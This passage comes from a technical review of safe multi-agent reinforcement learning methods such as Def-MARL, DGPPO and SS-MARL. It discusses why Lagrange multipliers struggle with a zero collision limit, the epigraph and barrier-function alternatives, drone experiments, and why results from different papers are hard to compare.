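The costs appear to be team totals, in which case SS-MARL stayed below one collision per agent at every team size. Its lead over MACPO is mostly due to its graph network, since InforMARL, which also has a graph network but no constraint, had about half as many collisions as MACPO. Comparing SS-MARL with InforMARL better shows the effect of constraints, because both use graph networks and see the same local information. SS-MARL's cost was 35% to 52% of InforMARL's.

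A policy trained with three agents also worked in teams of up to 96, with every agent reaching its goal in more than 90% of episodes. The policy trained with nine agents achieved this in only 3% of episodes, probably because the tests with larger teams allowed 200 steps instead of 100. The 96 agents had up to about five collisions each, so the result is stronger evidence of navigation ability than of safety.

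The same paper describes trials with three and six small wheeled vehicles, none of which collided. A motion-capture system supplied their positions, and low-level controllers made them follow paths that the policy produced for a simple simulated vehicle. The demonstrations are useful, but they had no baseline, and the paper gives no count of repeated trials.

Scal-MAPPO-L, from *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), limits the information each agent needs during training as well. Each agent uses information only from agents within $\kappa$ steps of it in a network, and the agents still update in sequence. The theory bounds the error from ignoring agents farther away, provided that their influence shrinks with distance, for instance by halving with each step.

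This is plausible for traffic lights, where a change at one junction takes time to reach the next and weakens on the way. It fails for the ant, because moving any leg immediately moves the torso they all share. It also fails for a limit on a city's total electricity use, because a building across town uses up the same allowance as one next door.

### Why a limit of zero is hard for a multiplier

The natural limit on collisions between real robots is zero. Because costs cannot be negative, the excess $e$ over this limit cannot be negative either, so the rule $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha e$ can never lower the multiplier.

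Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and the team's cost over four iterations is 4, 2, 1 and 0. The multiplier rises by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, then stays at 0.35. Even if a multiplier of 0.1 would have been enough to keep the team safe, training continues with 0.35, and each accidental collision raises it further. The cost part of the policy gradient grows in proportion to the multiplier, which makes training unstable.

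The single-agent result on zero duality gaps requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. No policy meets this condition when the limit is zero, because costs can't be negative, so a suitable multiplier may not exist even for one agent. For example, if an agent earns $2\sqrt{x}$ of reward from $x$ units of cost, its best choice under a multiplier $\lambda$ is $x=1/\lambda^2$. The cost is 0.01 with a multiplier of 10 and 0.0001 with a multiplier of 100, but no finite multiplier brings it to zero.

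### The epigraph form

Def-MARL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the multiplier with a budget. Let $J(\pi)$ now be a task loss to minimize, such as the distance from the goals, and let $h(\pi)$ be the worst safety violation at any moment. A negative $h$ means that the team always keeps some margin. The original problem is to minimize $J(\pi)$ subject to $h(\pi)\le0$. The epigraph form is

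$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\ \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\}\le 0.$$

For a given budget $z$, the inner problem finds the policy that comes closest to being both safe and within budget. The outer problem then finds the smallest budget for which such a policy exists. Take three policies:

| Policy | Task loss | Worst violation | Inner score, $z=4$ | Inner score, $z=5$ | Inner score, $z=10$ |
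| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Careful | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Very careful | 9 | −0.5 | 5 | 4 | −0.5 |

With a budget of 4, the lowest score is 0.2, so no policy qualifies. The smallest workable budget is 5. It gives the careful policy, which scores exactly zero and is the best safe policy. A budget of 10 also works, but it gives the very careful policy, which sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

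The method subtracts the budget from the loss rather than multiplying by it, so a large budget does not produce large gradients. It also limits the worst moment of an episode, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian limit only an average.

The epigraph form doesn't require convexity either. In the earlier two-agent game with a duality gap, the best safe product policy has a reward of 0.086. No multiplier makes this policy optimal, but an exact search over budgets would find it. Learning could still get stuck with both agents choosing 1.

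Def-MARL trains one policy that takes the budget as an input. During training, each episode starts with a random budget, and each step's loss is subtracted from it. After training, each agent searches for the smallest budget at which its safety critic predicts no violation. In theory, the agents should then share their budgets and all adopt the largest, but Zhang and colleagues found that skipping this step made little difference. On one navigation task, 97.9% of agents stayed safe without it and 96.9% with it.

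Errors in the critic matter more, so Zhang and colleagues require a predicted margin. On a task where agents line up between two points, raising the margin from zero to its maximum increased the share of safe agents from 93.4% to 100%, but also increased the task loss by about a quarter.

### Def-MARL in simulation and on drones

The simulated tests cover six particle tasks and two half-cheetah tasks, including the coupled half-cheetahs for which Gu and colleagues published no results. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of graph network for every method and trained each method with three seeds. Def-MARL achieved a near-100% safety rate and a low task loss on all eight tasks with one set of hyperparameters.

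MAPPO-Lagrangian with a nearly constant multiplier of 1 performed well on the tasks but often violated the constraint. With a multiplier of 5, it was safe but performed poorly. In a corridor task with three goals, agents trained with the first setting left one agent behind, and those trained with the second ignored the goals. In a third version, the multiplier started at 0.78 and had a learning rate of 0.003, which let it adapt, but training was much less stable than Def-MARL's.

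This is good evidence for the epigraph form when the limit is zero. It does not show that Def-MARL would beat a well-tuned multiplier when the limit is 25, where the multiplier can fall as well as rise. Zhang and colleagues also left out MACPO, saying that it performs similarly to MAPPO-Lagrangian and is slower. The SafePO rerun does not really support the claim of similar performance, since MACPO earned 41% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian on one half-cheetah task and less than half as much on the hopper.

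A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in teams of 512, so an average of two or three agents per episode broke the constraint.

Def-MARL's drone experiments are the strongest hardware evidence for any of these methods. Three small Crazyflie quadcopters had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. They succeeded from all 16 starting positions, and a team of seven succeeded in all nine of its trials. Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones' motion. A central planner never succeeded on its own, but it succeeded in 87.5% of trials when told which drone should go to which goal. Separate planners for each drone succeeded in 62.5% of trials with the same help.

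In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view. They lost sight of it for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL, 206 with the central planner and 251 with separate planners. The drones stayed safe in every trial with either Def-MARL or the central planner, but in only 44% of trials with separate planners.

Even with sixteen successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. The drone flights tested no other learning method, so they don't allow a direct comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian. The theoretical guarantee also requires a perfect critic and policy, and the method does not model disturbances or communication delays.

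### DGPPO: a barrier in place of a multiplier

DGPPO, from *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same group and also aims for zero violations. It uses a control barrier function, $B$, which is zero or negative in states from which the agents can stay safe. The published version requires that

$$B(\text{next state})\le 0.7\,B(\text{current state}).$$

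An agent can use up at most 30% of its remaining margin at each step. If its barrier value is −1, it may move to −0.7 and then to −0.49, but not straight to −0.2. The agent therefore slows its approach to danger, and its barrier value never crosses zero.

Designing such a function by hand is difficult when agents have limited sensors and neighbors come and go. DGPPO instead learns the worst violation that will occur if the agents continue with their current policy. This quantity automatically satisfies the condition because the worst future violation can only stay the same or fall as time passes, and for a negative number, staying the same is stricter than shrinking to 70% of its size. DGPPO learns it from episodes without random exploration, in addition to the usual exploratory ones, which doubles the amount of simulation.

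The policy update then treats each sample separately. If the sample satisfies the barrier condition, it contributes its ordinary task advantage. Otherwise, it contributes only a penalty based on the size of the breach. MACPO's recovery step also leaves out reward, but for the whole batch. DGPPO still has a penalty weight, which starts at 1 and doubles after 50% and again after 75% of training, regardless of how many violations occur.

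On seven simulated tasks with three agents each, DGPPO achieved the lowest task loss among the methods with safety rates near 100%. With a nearly fixed multiplier, MAPPO-Lagrangian was again either unsafe or too cautious. With a learning rate of 0.1, its costs and safety rates spiked frequently during training. On a transport task, replacing the learned barrier with the raw safety function lowered the safety rate by about 15%, which suggests learning the barrier is worth the extra simulation.

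The agents are safe if the barrier condition holds in every state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to achieve this, and they do not cover environments with random dynamics.

### Correcting actions with a learned model

*DeepSafeMPC* (2024) adds a safety check at run time, which MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian lack. It trains a central network to predict how the environment will respond to the agents' actions, and model predictive control uses these predictions to keep the agents in safe states. The paper tests the method on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

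Such a check depends on accurate predictions. In the drone experiments, the separate planners predicted that the other drones would keep their current velocity, which caused many of their safety failures. A central model that receives every agent's planned action avoids that error, but it requires fast communication with all of them.

### Comparing results across papers

Each of these papers reports that its method beats its baselines, but the results do not add up to a ranking. MAPPO-Lagrangian in particular is a different baseline each time:

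| Experiments | Starting multiplier | Multiplier learning rate | Cost limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues, MuJoCo | 0.78 | 0.001 in the paper, 0.0000001 in the official code | 0.2 to 10 |
| MAFOCOPS, MuJoCo | 0.38 to 0.59 | as in the official code | 25 to 80 |
| MAFOCOPS, robotic hands | 0.14 and 0.68 | 0.0000001 and 0.0000009 | 15 and 110 |
| Def-MARL | 1 and 5, or 0.78 | 0.0000001, or 0.003 | 0 |
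| DGPPO | two values | 0.0000001, or 0.1 | 0 |

In both the Def-MARL and DGPPO experiments, the higher learning rate was the lowest at which safety affected what the method learned. These two rates differ by a factor of about 33, so a rate that works for one set of tasks may be useless for another.

The measures of safety differ too. Zhao and colleagues report average cost, Def-MARL and DGPPO report the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode, and SS-MARL reports a success rate that doesn't account for collisions. A team could do well on one measure and badly on another. If one agent in a team of ten collides once in every episode, the safety rate is 90% and the average cost is well below a limit of 25, yet no episode is free of collisions.

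A fair comparison would give all methods the same network and cost limit, and tune each multiplier with the same amount of effort. Until someone runs one, the differences in what the methods assume and promise are a better guide to choosing between them:

| Method | Main assumptions | Safety guarantee | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAFOCOPS | Safe starting policy; each cost depends on one agent's action | Bound on violations, with the same error as Lemma 4.3 | Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo; two tasks with robotic hands |
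| SS-MARL | Agents can communicate with neighbors; each cost depends on one agent's action | Limits met at every update, with the same error | Simulated navigation and formations; three and six small vehicles |
| Scal-MAPPO-L | Influence shrinks with distance | Limits met by an idealized version | Simulated benchmarks |
| Def-MARL | Deterministic dynamics; similar agents | No violations if the critic and policy are optimal | Eight simulated tasks; up to seven drones |
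| DGPPO | Deterministic dynamics; agents sense their neighbors | No violations if the barrier condition holds in every state | Seven simulated tasks |
| DeepSafeMPC | An accurate central model of the dynamics | Depends on the model's errors | Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo |
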